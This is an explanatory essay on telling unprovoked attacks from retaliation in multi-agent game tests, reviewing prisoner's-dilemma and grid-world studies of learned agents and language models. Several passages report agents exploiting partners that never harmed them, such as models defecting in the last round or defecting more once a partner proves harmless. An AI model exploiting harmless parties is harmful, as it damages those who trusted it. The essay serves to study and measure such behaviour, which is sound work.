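# Telling First Strikes from Retaliation When Testing Learned Agents for Aggression

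## Why a count of attacks does not show who started

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to earn reward. The environments are mostly games, such as one in which two players choose whether to cooperate, or one in which a dozen figures gather apples on a grid. In many of these games, one agent can harm another by taking its points, freezing it with a beam or driving it away from food. Researchers now have language models play similar games. The obvious way to measure aggression in any of these games is to count harmful acts.

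Attacks are easy to count, but the total is hard to interpret because it does not show what prompted them. Suppose an agent attacks nine times in a test. It may have attacked partners who left it alone, retaliated against partners who attacked it, or enforced a rule it learned in training against players who broke it. The total is nine in each case, although a developer would want to correct the first kind of agent and might want to keep the others.

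A first strike, or unprovoked harm, is a harmful act against a co-player who has not yet harmed the agent in that episode (one run of the game). A provocation is a harmful act by a co-player that precedes the agent's own and could prompt it. Retaliation is harm done to a co-player because that co-player did harm earlier. A time-stamped log is enough to identify first strikes, since they depend only on the order of attacks. If two players who have done no harm attack each other at the same moment, both have struck first. Retaliation is harder to identify because it also depends on why the agent attacked, and an agent that attacks at random will often do so just after being attacked.

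Pre-emption is a first strike made because the agent expects an attack. Human experiments suggest that it can account for most of the unprovoked harm in a test. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a game that Simunovic and colleagues introduced in 2013. Whoever presses a button first pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen, and leaves the other player unable to strike back. Almost half of the participants pressed when both players had a working button. When only one player had a working button, 1 of 26 participants pressed it. The other player had done nothing in either condition, and the conditions differed only in whether that player could attack. To rule out pre-emption, a test therefore needs a co-player that the agent knows to be harmless, because an agent facing a co-player that never attacks still cannot know in advance that no attack is coming.

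### What a test can observe

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define it as a probability distribution over the agent's actions, conditioned on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. With two players and two moves each, every round has four possible outcomes, so 262,144 different histories can precede the tenth round. An episode follows only one of them, and which one depends partly on the co-player. If no co-player ever attacks, the agent never uses the part of its policy that governs how it responds to attack.

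Melting Pot, the suite of test games that Leibo's team built at DeepMind and Google Brain, applies this observation. Developers can train their agents in a game as much as they like. Testers then place these "focal" agents among background players that the agents never met in training. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background players, and the test mostly measures whether the agents' own way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the test usually measures whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. The second version, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Its main score is the average reward of the focal agents, which is a poor guide to aggression because an agent that profits from robbing its neighbours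 scores well. Testers can also measure the background players' reward as a secondary matter, which would show the damage but not who started the conflict.

Melting Pot contributes the held-out co-player, a partner kept out of training. A test for aggression must also control when that partner attacks, and the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest way to see why. Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the partner does, a player therefore scores more in any single round by defecting, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Defecting raises one player's score and lowers the other's, so it can stand in for an attack.

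In a repeated game, players can base their moves on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) writes both strategies as functions of the history and pairs them with each other, and they cooperate in every round. A log of that match, however long, doesn't show which player is which or that either would punish defection.

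### Ten rounds with three partners

An agent that never defects first can have the same pooled count of defections as one that defects regardless of what its partner does. For example, a tester might run each agent through two ten-round games against scripted co-players, meaning partners whose behaviour is fixed in advance. One co-player never defects and the other always does. Tit-for-tat defects 0 times against the first. Against the second, it cooperates in round 1, when it has no move to copy, and then defects 9 times, for a total of 9 defections in 20 rounds. An agent that ignores history and defects at random 45% of the time has an expected 4.5 defections in each game, which is also 9 in 20.

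Splitting the count by partner separates tit-for-tat, which scores 0 and 9, from the random agent, which averages 4.5 and 4.5. But grim trigger also scores 0 and 9, so to tell it from tit-for-tat the tester needs a partner that defects only in round 3. Against that partner, tit-for-tat defects once, in round 4, while grim trigger defects seven times, in rounds 4 through 10.

Number of defections in ten rounds (expected number for the random agent):

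| Agent | Partner never defects | Partner defects only in round 3 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Random, 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Defects only after two defections in a row | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The last row shows why the persistent partner is included. An agent that tolerates one defection but retaliates after two in a row looks like a pure cooperator against both the peaceful partner and the partner that defects once, so only the persistent partner reveals that it retaliates.

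The peaceful partner is just as hard to replace. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but always defects in round 10, when the partner has no chance left to reply. Against the partner that defects once, this last defection could be mistaken for delayed retaliation. Against the persistent partner, it looks the same as the agent's other eight defections. It is clearly a first strike only against the peaceful partner, which never provokes the agent. Agents like this exist. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that the language model Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds of ten-round games, but never in the tenth.

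Researchers do not always use all three partners. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which language models faced four fixed policies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and a random player that defects half the time. No partner defects exactly once. The random player's isolated defections would eventually expose a grim trigger, but it rarely follows a defection with the run of cooperation the test needs. The chance that it cooperates for seven rounds in a row is 1 in 128.

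### Three rates in place of one count

The design leads to three measures, and each has its own denominator.

The **first-strike rate** is the fraction of rounds in which the agent attacks, counting only rounds with no earlier attack by the partner.

The **retaliation rate** is the number of provocations that the agent answers with at least one attack within the next *w* rounds, divided by the number of provocations that leave *w* rounds to play.

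**Persistence** is the number of rounds from the partner's last attack to the end of the agent's unbroken run of attacks in response. If the agent does not retaliate within *w* rounds, persistence is 0.

With *w* set to 1, tit-for-tat has a first-strike rate of 0 and a retaliation rate of 1. Its persistence is 1 against the partner that defects in round 3. Grim trigger has the same two rates, but its persistence against that partner is 7, which is a minimum because the game ended before the agent stopped defecting. The random agent has a first-strike rate and a retaliation rate of 0.45, and its persistence averages about 0.8.

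The partners provide different amounts of data for these formulas. The peaceful partner gives the agent ten chances for a first strike per episode, the partner that defects in round 3 gives three, and the persistent partner gives one. Even with ten chances, an agent that strikes first on 5% of its opportunities will get through a peaceful episode without attacking about 60% of the time, so the tester has to run many episodes before a lack of attacks is good evidence that the agent doesn't strike first. Persistence is undefined against a partner that never stops attacking.

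It also matters how the partner stops. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in a game where players choose amounts rather than cooperating or defecting. The experimenters injected a betrayal in round 6, and the agent retaliated. In round 7 they had the partner cut its amount from 5.625 to 2.5, which the paper treats as an apology, and the agent eased off. This is good evidence that the agent responds to conciliation. The test does not show how long the retaliation would have lasted if the partner had merely returned to its old behaviour, which is what persistence is meant to measure.

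The window *w* is a judgement call. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) lists a classical strategy that copies the partner's move before last, so it retaliates reliably but a round late. Its retaliation for a single defection is counted only if the window is at least two rounds. But a wider window also counts more coincidences as retaliation. With a three-round window, the random agent appears to retaliate against 83% of provocations by chance. Published scoring formulas for language models mostly use a one-round window, which avoids this problem but misses slow retaliators.

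Even with a short window, a retaliation rate means little on its own. Affonso gives the share of rounds in which each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. Turned around, his figures show Claude Opus 4.6 defecting after 95.5% of defections and GPT-5 Nano after 99.0%. They look like equally vengeful players. But after an opponent's cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 defected 7.2% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 97.9%. GPT-5 Nano was hardly responding to its opponents at all. (Defection after a cooperative round is not quite a first strike, because the opponent may have defected earlier, but the contrast is too large for that to explain.)

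The best remedy is to use the partners in pairs. The partner that never defects and the one that defects in round 3 behave identically in rounds 1 and 2. Since players move simultaneously, the agent cannot tell them apart until it has made its third move. Any difference in how often it attacks the two partners in round 4, averaged over enough episodes, must therefore come from the provocation. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for the random agent. This comparison justifies the "because" in the definition of retaliation.

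### Why self-play logs are not a substitute

Self-play training, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, produces enormous logs. Computing the three rates from these logs would be convenient but problematic, because the agent's own acts shape the provocations it receives.

If two tit-for-tat players play ten rounds and one defects by accident in round 3, the other copies the defection in round 4, the first copies that in round 5, and so on until the end. Each player finishes with four defections and the same retaliation rate. Only the accidental defection in round 3 distinguishes them, and it is easy to miss in a real log with noise and more players.

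The problem is worse the more reliably an agent strikes first, because fewer rounds remain in which it has not been provoked. When two copies of an unconditional defector meet, both attack in round 1, and every attack from round 2 onward follows a provocation, so only the first of the ten rounds helps estimate the first-strike rate. The retaliation rate is 1, the same as for tit-for-tat.

A low count of attacks can also mislead. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) includes an agent whose probability of punishing defectors the experimenters fixed at 1. When agents of this design trained together, they learned to avoid punishment by defecting less, so punishment became infrequent even though they were as ready to punish as ever. The same kind of agent kept punishing at a high rate against rule-based opponents, which do not learn, so a tester with only the self-play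 logs would have wrongly concluded that it was mild.

Statistical methods can recover some information about an agent's strategy from its choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had human subjects state their strategies and then checked whether standard methods could infer them from the round-by-round choices. The methods did fairly well, under certain conditions. However, most of the subjects used one of three simple strategies (always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger), and the researcher typically has to list the candidate strategies beforehand. Nobody has such a list for a neural network. Reading the logs by eye is no more reliable. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people tried to work out strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted equally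 well, they tended to infer a punishing one. A human reviewer may well see retaliation in a record that does not contain enough information to tell whether it occurred.

Scripting the partner solves the problem only if the script ignores what the agent does. Tit-for-tat is scripted, but an agent that plays against it still provokes the defections it receives. The peaceful, one-defection and persistent partners all follow a list of moves written before the game starts, so every agent under test receives the same treatment. Tests with these partners cannot show whether retaliation deters, because the partners do not react to punishment. They may also produce sequences of moves that the agent never met in training. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents can do well among unfamiliar players only if self-play has already explored similar behaviour. An agent trained only with cooperators may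 therefore answer the first defection it meets with seven of its own because nothing in its training shaped a response.

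## Trained agents facing partners that always cooperate or always defect

To learn when to cooperate and how to respond to defection, an agent must train with partners that do some of each. Selfish agents that learn together usually end up defecting in every round, so they get little practice at judging when to cooperate. Baker (2020) tried to solve this problem at OpenAI in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. His agents learned to cooperate with each other. He then paired them with one partner that always cooperates and another that always defects, to test whether they would also retaliate. The study is six years old and its agents were small neural networks, but researchers still use the same two partners.

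### Agents that are unsure who their friends are

At the start of each training episode, Baker's program splits the agents at random into groups. Two agents either form a pair or stay on their own. Within a group, it draws random weights that set how much each member's reward depends on the others' payoffs, and stores them in a matrix whose rows each add up to 1. An agent whose row is (0.7, 0.3), for example, learns from 70% of its own payoff plus 30% of its partner's.

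Each agent sees only a copy of this matrix with random noise added, along with the noise level. The program draws that level separately for each agent, so one agent may know the matrix almost exactly while its partner has little idea of it. At test time, Baker removes all the sharing and noise, so each agent knows that it is playing only for its own payoff.

The payoffs help explain why the noise matters. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other loses 2. Suppose an agent puts weight *w* on its partner's payoff and 1 − *w* on its own. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4 − 6*w*. When the partner defects, cooperating is worth 6*w* − 2 and defecting is worth 0. In both cases, cooperating is better if *w* is above one third.

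In a single round, then, an agent has reason to care what its partner does only if it is unsure of *w*, in which case a partner that cooperates is more likely to be in the same group. Baker hypothesised that agents trained under this uncertainty would learn to respond to each other's behaviour.

His variations on the training support the hypothesis. When group members shared rewards equally and saw the matrix without noise, they never learned to reciprocate. When both agents saw the same noisy copy of the matrix, they ended up always defecting. When they saw different noisy copies with the same noise level, they cooperated with each other, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

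### The test with two fixed partners

The test game lasts ten rounds. In training, each round had a 10% chance of being the last. The agents never know how long a game will last, so they cannot plan to defect safely in the final round. Baker trained each kind of agent ten times and reports averages.

The selfish baseline used the same learning algorithm without shared rewards or noise, and its agents learned to defect against each other constantly. The agents with uncertain preferences learned to cooperate with each other, and they did so sooner when the noise could be larger. They also defected more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, which is good evidence that they responded to what their partner did rather than cooperating with everyone.

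Baker counts an agent's defections against each partner and treats a larger gap between the two counts as a sign of a more reciprocal agent. In one experiment he also labels a policy reciprocal if it defects at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator.

Very different agents can have the same gap. Every defection against the constant cooperator is a first strike, so that count divided by ten is the agent's first-strike rate. Subtracting it from the count against the constant defector loses this rate.

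| Agent's behaviour | Defections against cooperator | Defections against defector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strikes first, retaliates late | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks a cooperator every other round | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Spares a cooperator in one round only | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 0 |

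The first two agents in the table have the same difference, although one never attacks a peaceful partner and the other does so in half of all rounds. The third attacks a peaceful partner nine times out of ten and still meets Baker's cut-off. An agent that defects at random 45% of the time would meet the cut-off in about 41% of tests that use a single pair of games, so applying the label also requires averaging over many games.

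Baker's self-play results give some evidence of how an agent would treat a partner that always cooperates. If two copies of an agent cooperate for all ten rounds, each sees what it would see from such a partner, so a deterministic agent would cooperate with that partner too. Averages over training runs are harder to interpret. A group of five tit-for-tat players and five unconditional cooperators has the same mean difference, 4.5, as ten agents that each retaliate against half of all defections.

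The simplest remedy is to report both counts, as *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) does for language models. Its "troublemaking rate" is how often a model defects against a partner that always cooperates, and its "exploitability rate" is how often the model cooperates with a partner that always defects.

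Even two separate counts cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because neither of Baker's partners ever switches from defecting to cooperating. Baker warns that tit-for-tat players may never recover from a single mistaken defection, but his test could not show how readily his own agents forgave.

### Attacking someone who harmed a third party

Baker also trained groups of three agents. In each round, the program picked two to play the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Each agent had a random identity code so the others could recognise it later.

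Baker's Hold Out test replaces one of the three agents with a constant cooperator or a constant defector. The agent under test watches this fixed partner play against the remaining agent and meets it only in the last round. Agents trained with uncertain preferences usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. Selfish agents and agents trained without noise never learned to do so.

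Before that last round, the fixed partner had no chance to harm the agent under test. If the agent defects, it strikes first, and the attack would look unprovoked in a log of the encounter between the two. But the attack may also be retaliation, because the partner may have harmed someone else earlier. To avoid calling such an agent a plain aggressor, a tester has to record what each player did to everyone. The tester can then count first strikes against players who had harmed others separately from first strikes against players who had harmed no one.

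This record would still leave the motive unclear. Against a known defector, cooperating loses 2 points and defecting loses nothing, so the agent may be attacking pre-emptively, only to protect itself. The remaining agent has also probably been retaliating against the constant defector, so the watching agent has seen both sides defect. An agent that defects whenever it has seen a lot of defection, no matter who was responsible, would therefore pass the test.

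Baker's Prior Rapport game requires the agent to distinguish between two individuals. The agent first plays a few rounds with another trained agent, then watches that partner play a constant defector, and finally plays both of them. It cooperated more with its earlier partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some training runs, though Baker stresses that the behaviour was far from perfect. The agents learned to do this only if they had trained with noise and had often played against older versions of themselves.

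I expect familiarity explains some of this preference, since the agent had played with one partner and only watched the other.

 A stranger that the agent had only watched cooperating would make a better comparison.

Prior Rapport also raises the question of how to judge a player who punishes a defector. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where one player can give up some of its payoff to give another a larger benefit, and the recipient then rates the donor. Under a first-order rule, the rating depends only on what the donor did, so refusing to help a known defector is rated as badly as refusing to help anyone else. Under a second-order rule, the rating also depends on the recipient's reputation, so punishing a defector can count as justified.

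Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of reputation by having each donor meet each recipient only once. Their learning agent still treated partners differently according to reputation, although its payoff fell from 99% to 79% of what full cooperation would earn. In a prisoner's dilemma version, however, the agent learned to exploit partners in good standing. An agent that responds to reputation may therefore use it to find easy victims as well as to punish offenders.

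Testers can also assign reputations directly. *SODE* (2026) pairs language models for a single round with strangers whose public scores are high, medium or low, so a model can't be retaliating for an earlier round. It separately varies whether the model's own choice will be public, since a model may spare a stranger only to protect its own reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), simple learning agents are shown a partner's reputation with a set probability and otherwise treat it as good. Varying that probability would show how much of an agent's aggression depends on information about the partner's past.

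### Counting deaths in Oasis

Defection in a matrix game only stands in for an attack. In Oasis, a simulated physical world that Baker built, three agents can attack each other directly. Each agent starts with 20 health and loses 1 per step, and a successful attack takes another 5 from the target. Agents recover health by eating, but there is only enough food for two. An agent that dies receives a penalty of 100 and stays out of play for 100 steps.

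Baker measured average reward, the number of deaths and how evenly the deaths were spread among agents. Selfish agents died more often, and their deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among agents trained with uncertain preferences, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and keeping the third away from the food.

These measures do not show who attacked first or how many attacks there were. An agent that cannot reach food will starve in about 20 steps without anyone touching it. The two survivors may have attacked a peaceful neighbour, driven off an aggressor or just stood in the way. Oasis had no scripted partners, so there was no peaceful or aggressive neighbour for comparison. The experiment does show that total deaths can fall while one individual is treated much worse.

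### Newer ways to train reciprocity

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, train language models to reciprocate without Baker's random reward sharing. They use a method called Advantage Alignment. A player's advantage in a round, *A*, measures how much better things went for that player than usual. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with

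*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* *A*₂(*t*) Σ *γ*^(*t* − *k*) *A*₁(*k*),

where player 1 is the agent, player 2 is its partner, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The constant *β* sets the strength of the extra term, and *γ* gives recent rounds more weight. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the term favours actions that hurt the partner.

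Piche and colleagues tested the models against a constant cooperator and a constant defector in ten-round games, and they report the reward for each pairing. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, so an agent that defects in a fraction *f* of rounds earns an average of 3 + 2*f* per round against the cooperator and *f* against the defector. Readers can therefore calculate both defection rates from the rewards. The trained models cooperated with the cooperator and lost only the first round to the defector, much as tit-for-tat would.

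The models were less restrained in a game about dividing items. Against a fixed cooperator, they averaged 134 points and left their partner with 102.7, whereas two cooperators would earn about 128 each. Two of the eight training runs produced models that were always greedy, but these explain only part of the shortfall. A scripted greedy player leaves a cooperator with 68.3 points. Even if both greedy models did the same, the cooperators facing the other six averaged only about 114, still below 128. So models that reliably punish defectors can still exploit partners that have not harmed them.

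The paper also includes a sample prisoner's dilemma game in which a model punishes one defection and then returns to cooperation. Grim trigger would have kept defecting, but a single game cannot establish how often the models return to cooperation after a defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation from agents with much less goodwill. Their agents played half of their training games against other learners and half against random strategies that respond only to the previous round. The agents had to work out from play which kind of partner they faced, and when the researchers told them instead, they ended up defecting against each other. Uncertainty also helped Baker's agents, which learned to cooperate sooner in the prisoner's dilemma when the noise could be larger. Weis and colleagues explain their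 result differently. In their account, agents learn to pressure partners into cooperating, and two agents that pressure each other both end up cooperating more.

This training gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner that never retaliates. The best reply to a constant cooperator is to defect every time, and during training the agents defected heavily once they had identified a partner that did not play something like tit-for-tat. Cooperation among such agents is therefore poor evidence that they would leave a harmless stranger alone.

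Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) program retaliation into their agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a hostile policy. It keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than cooperation would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then tries cooperation again. The designers therefore choose the length of each punishment, which Baker's test did not measure.

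In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent without the switch averaged 0.7 points while a selfish learner averaged 3.7. With the switch, the two players together earned 5.99 of a possible 6. But these partners learn during the experiment, so their behaviour depends partly on how the agent treats them.

Morri and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid world where players gather apples, clean a river and can zap each other. Over training, agents attempted about 11,000 zaps when playing copies of themselves. Against a selfish learner, the switching agent attempted about 60,000, and even the version with no hostile policy attempted about 31,000, though both figures varied widely between runs. They report only totals, so the extra zaps could be retaliation against a more aggressive partner or first strikes against one that was only gathering apples.

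## Language models facing a partner that defects once, at random or always

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won, and researchers still use the vocabulary that came out of the tournament. A strategy is *nice* if it is never the first to defect, *retaliatory* if it answers a defection by defecting, and *forgiving* if it will cooperate again afterwards. Tit-for-tat is all three. Grim trigger is nice and retaliatory but never forgives.

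These words describe strategies, but someone testing a language model has only a record of moves. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) therefore defined the words with formulas in *Nicer Than Humans*.

The **nice** score is 1 for a game in which the agent is not the first to defect, and 0 otherwise.

The **retaliatory** score is the share of provocations that the agent answers by defecting in the next round. A partner's defection counts as a provocation only if it comes in the first round or follows a cooperative move by the agent.

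The **forgiving** score rises when the agent cooperates again after a defection. It falls when the agent keeps defecting after the partner returns to cooperation.

**Troublemaking** is meant to measure an agent's tendency to defect unprovoked. It is the number of times the agent defects after its partner cooperates, divided by the number of times it could have done so. A defection in round 1 also counts as unprovoked.

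### Why grim trigger counts as a troublemaker

The troublemaking formula uses only the previous round. In the ten-round game against a partner that defects only in round 3, it counts grim trigger's defection in round 4 as a response. The partner cooperates again from round 4 on, so the formula counts all six defections in rounds 5 through 10 as unprovoked.

Scores against a partner that defects only in round 3 (expected scores for the random agent):

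| Agent | Nice | Retaliatory | Troublemaking | First-strike rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Random, defects two thirds of the time | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always defects | 0 | No provocation counted | 1 | 1 |

(The table treats round 1 as a chance to make trouble. The written definition leaves it out of the denominator, which would let some agents score above 1.)

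Grim trigger never defects first, but it has the same troublemaking score as an agent that defects at random in two rounds out of three.

An agent that always defects can score the maximum on both retaliation and troublemaking. Suppose its partner defects in round 1 and cooperates afterwards. The opening defection is a provocation, and the agent defects in round 2, so its retaliatory score is 1. It also takes every chance to defect after cooperation, so its troublemaking score is 1 as well. The agent would have made the same moves against any partner. Against the partner that defects in round 3, it has no retaliatory score, because the partner's only defection follows one of the agent's own.

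Checking the whole history instead of one round would stop a test from classing grim trigger's retaliation as a first strike, but it would also excuse renewed attacks. An agent might punish the partner's round 3 defection in round 4, cooperate for three rounds and defect again in round 8. The round 8 defection would not count as a first strike, because the partner had already defected, or as persistence, because the run of punishment ended in round 4. A tester needs to count such renewed attacks separately.

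If the partner never defects, checking only the previous round gives the same result as checking the full history, so troublemaking equals the first-strike rate.

### Random partners of varying hostility

Fontana and colleagues tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All three are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In each 100-round game, the partner cooperated with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting.

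They first checked whether the models understood the prompt by asking about payoffs, earlier moves and running totals. The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. This check is useful in a test for aggression because a model that misreads the record may retaliate for a defection that never happened.

The researchers also had to decide how much of the game history to show Llama 2. When it saw the full history of a game against a partner that always defected, it settled into defection within 5 to 10 rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers chose the ten-round window because they regarded defection as the only logical reply to such a partner, so Llama 2's continued defection against hostile partners is partly a result of that choice.

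With the window fixed, the models differed most in how they treated fairly cooperative partners. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply once the partner's rate passed about 60%. GPT-3.5's behavior depended less on its partner's. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with hostile partners and didn't always cooperate even with a partner that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated in nearly every round with a partner that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any other partner.

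Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 exploitative, and it scored high on troublemaking against every partner except the constant cooperator. But grim trigger would produce much the same record without a single first strike. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, the first defection would come around round 10, and grim trigger would never cooperate again. Over 100 rounds it would cooperate about 10% of the time and score about 0.90 on troublemaking. An exploiter would gain most from the constant cooperator, the one partner against which Llama 3 did not score high. When the researchers compared each record with a list of classic strategies, grim trigger was the best match for Llama 3 at every level of hostility.

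A grudge may not explain everything, because Llama 3 saw only ten rounds at a time. An agent that defected whenever those ten rounds included a defection by its partner would cooperate about 38% of the time with the 90% cooperator. Llama 3 stayed below 30%, so it probably defected in some rounds when the moves on display gave it no reason to. (The prompt also contained running totals, which might have revealed older defections.)

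The nice score needs similar care because how hard it is to be nice depends on the partner. An agent only has to cooperate in round 1 to be nice to a constant defector, but it has to cooperate in all 100 rounds to be nice to a constant cooperator. An agent that defects at random 20% of the time would be nice in 80% of games with the constant defector and in almost none with the constant cooperator.

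GPT-3.5 had the lowest nice scores, though they stayed above 0.5 even with the constant cooperator. It may have struck first in almost half of those games. The score does not measure how often it defected in each game, and a 0.7% chance of defecting unprovoked in each round would be enough to produce a first strike in about half of 100-round games.

Random partners also offer few chances to observe a first strike, because they soon defect themselves. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time first defects around the tenth round of each game on average, and one that cooperates half the time does so around the second. Nearly all the usable evidence on first strikes in this study comes from games with the constant cooperator.

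### One defection, then cooperation

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, controlled the provocation more tightly. They had one of GPT-4's partners defect in round 1 and cooperate in the next nine rounds, to see whether GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would start cooperating again. It never did, so its persistence was at least 9, the most that a ten-round game can record after an opening defection. Its troublemaking score would be 0.89, although it defected only after its partner had.

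The researchers set GPT-4 to give its most likely answer every time, so repeating the same game would have added little. Instead, they varied the prompt by reordering the options, renaming them, and expressing the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, but GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving.

GPT-4's behavior changed when it was given information about its partner. Told in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, including the first. In another version, it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it was cooperating again by round 3. That warning about mistakes cut the persistence of its defection from at least 9 rounds to 1.

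GPT-4's defection in the advance-warning version makes it harder to call its original behaviour a grudge. From round 2 on, the partner cooperates whatever GPT-4 does, and defecting against it scores higher than cooperating. An agent seeking revenge and an agent exploiting an easy victim would therefore both defect until the end. GPT-4 also knew how many rounds there would be, and in standard game theory, selfish players who know when the game ends should defect in every round.

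A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the agent's play against this partner with its play against one that never defects. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a constant cooperator. They conclude that GPT-4 mostly defected, especially after a single defection by the other player. The provocation evidently mattered, but it may not explain all of GPT-4's defections.

Round 1 is also an awkward time for the partner to defect, because the agent gets only one chance to strike first and the partner has no cooperation to betray yet. A model might respond quite differently to a stranger that defects immediately than to a partner that defects once after cooperating reliably.

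### A betrayal after cooperation

The betrayal and apology in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* come in rounds 6 and 7, after two players have already settled into cooperation. The players are firms that choose how much to produce, and a larger total lowers the price for both. A firm that produces *x* while the other produces *y* earns

*x*(15 − *x* − *y*).

If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1, which gives them the highest combined profit. If each maximises its own profit, each produces 5 and earns 25.

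The partner defected by producing 5.625, the most profitable reply to a firm producing 3.75. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini Pro, responded by producing 5. It returned to 3.75 when the partner cut its output to 2.5.

The agent's increase, which the paper describes as punishment, reduced the partner's profit from 31.6 to 24.6 if we pair the amounts as the paper does. A purely selfish agent would have caused much of that reduction, because the most profitable reply to the partner's 5.625 is about 4.69, which would have reduced the partner's profit to 26.4. Going up to 5 instead reduced the agent's own profit by 0.1 and its partner's by another 1.8. Only that further 1.8 looks like punishment, and even that is uncertain because both players had started at 5. In games with graded choices, a tester should measure retaliation from the selfish reply, not from the cooperative amount.

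The agent's restraint in round 7 is stronger evidence about its disposition. When its partner produced 2.5, the agent could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25. It produced 3.75 and earned 32.8, passing up a substantial extra profit that would have come at the expense of a partner that had backed down.

Still, the paper shows only one run of this test and does not report how often the result recurs. The prompt may also have shaped the response. For another game in the paper, the researchers instruct the agent to punish a partner that exploits it. If the agent in the production game received similar instructions, it retaliated partly because it was told to.

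The same experiment shows why it helps to include a peaceful stretch at the end of the game. In a run without the injected betrayal, one agent raised its amount to 4.5 in round 9 while its partner stayed at 3.75. This was a small first strike, which would have been hard to distinguish from retaliation after the betrayal in round 6.

### Defection that rises as the partner proves harmless

Some agents attack only once they are confident nobody will hit back. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model played 50 games against each of five partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave each round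 only a 70% chance of being followed by another.

The researchers wanted to know what the model believed about its partner as it reasoned. They cut off each written trace after every sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the partner's strategy and one about the model's next move. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

Against the constant cooperator, the average probability of the correct strategy rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten and 1.0 in the last ten. The probability of defecting rose with it, from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98.

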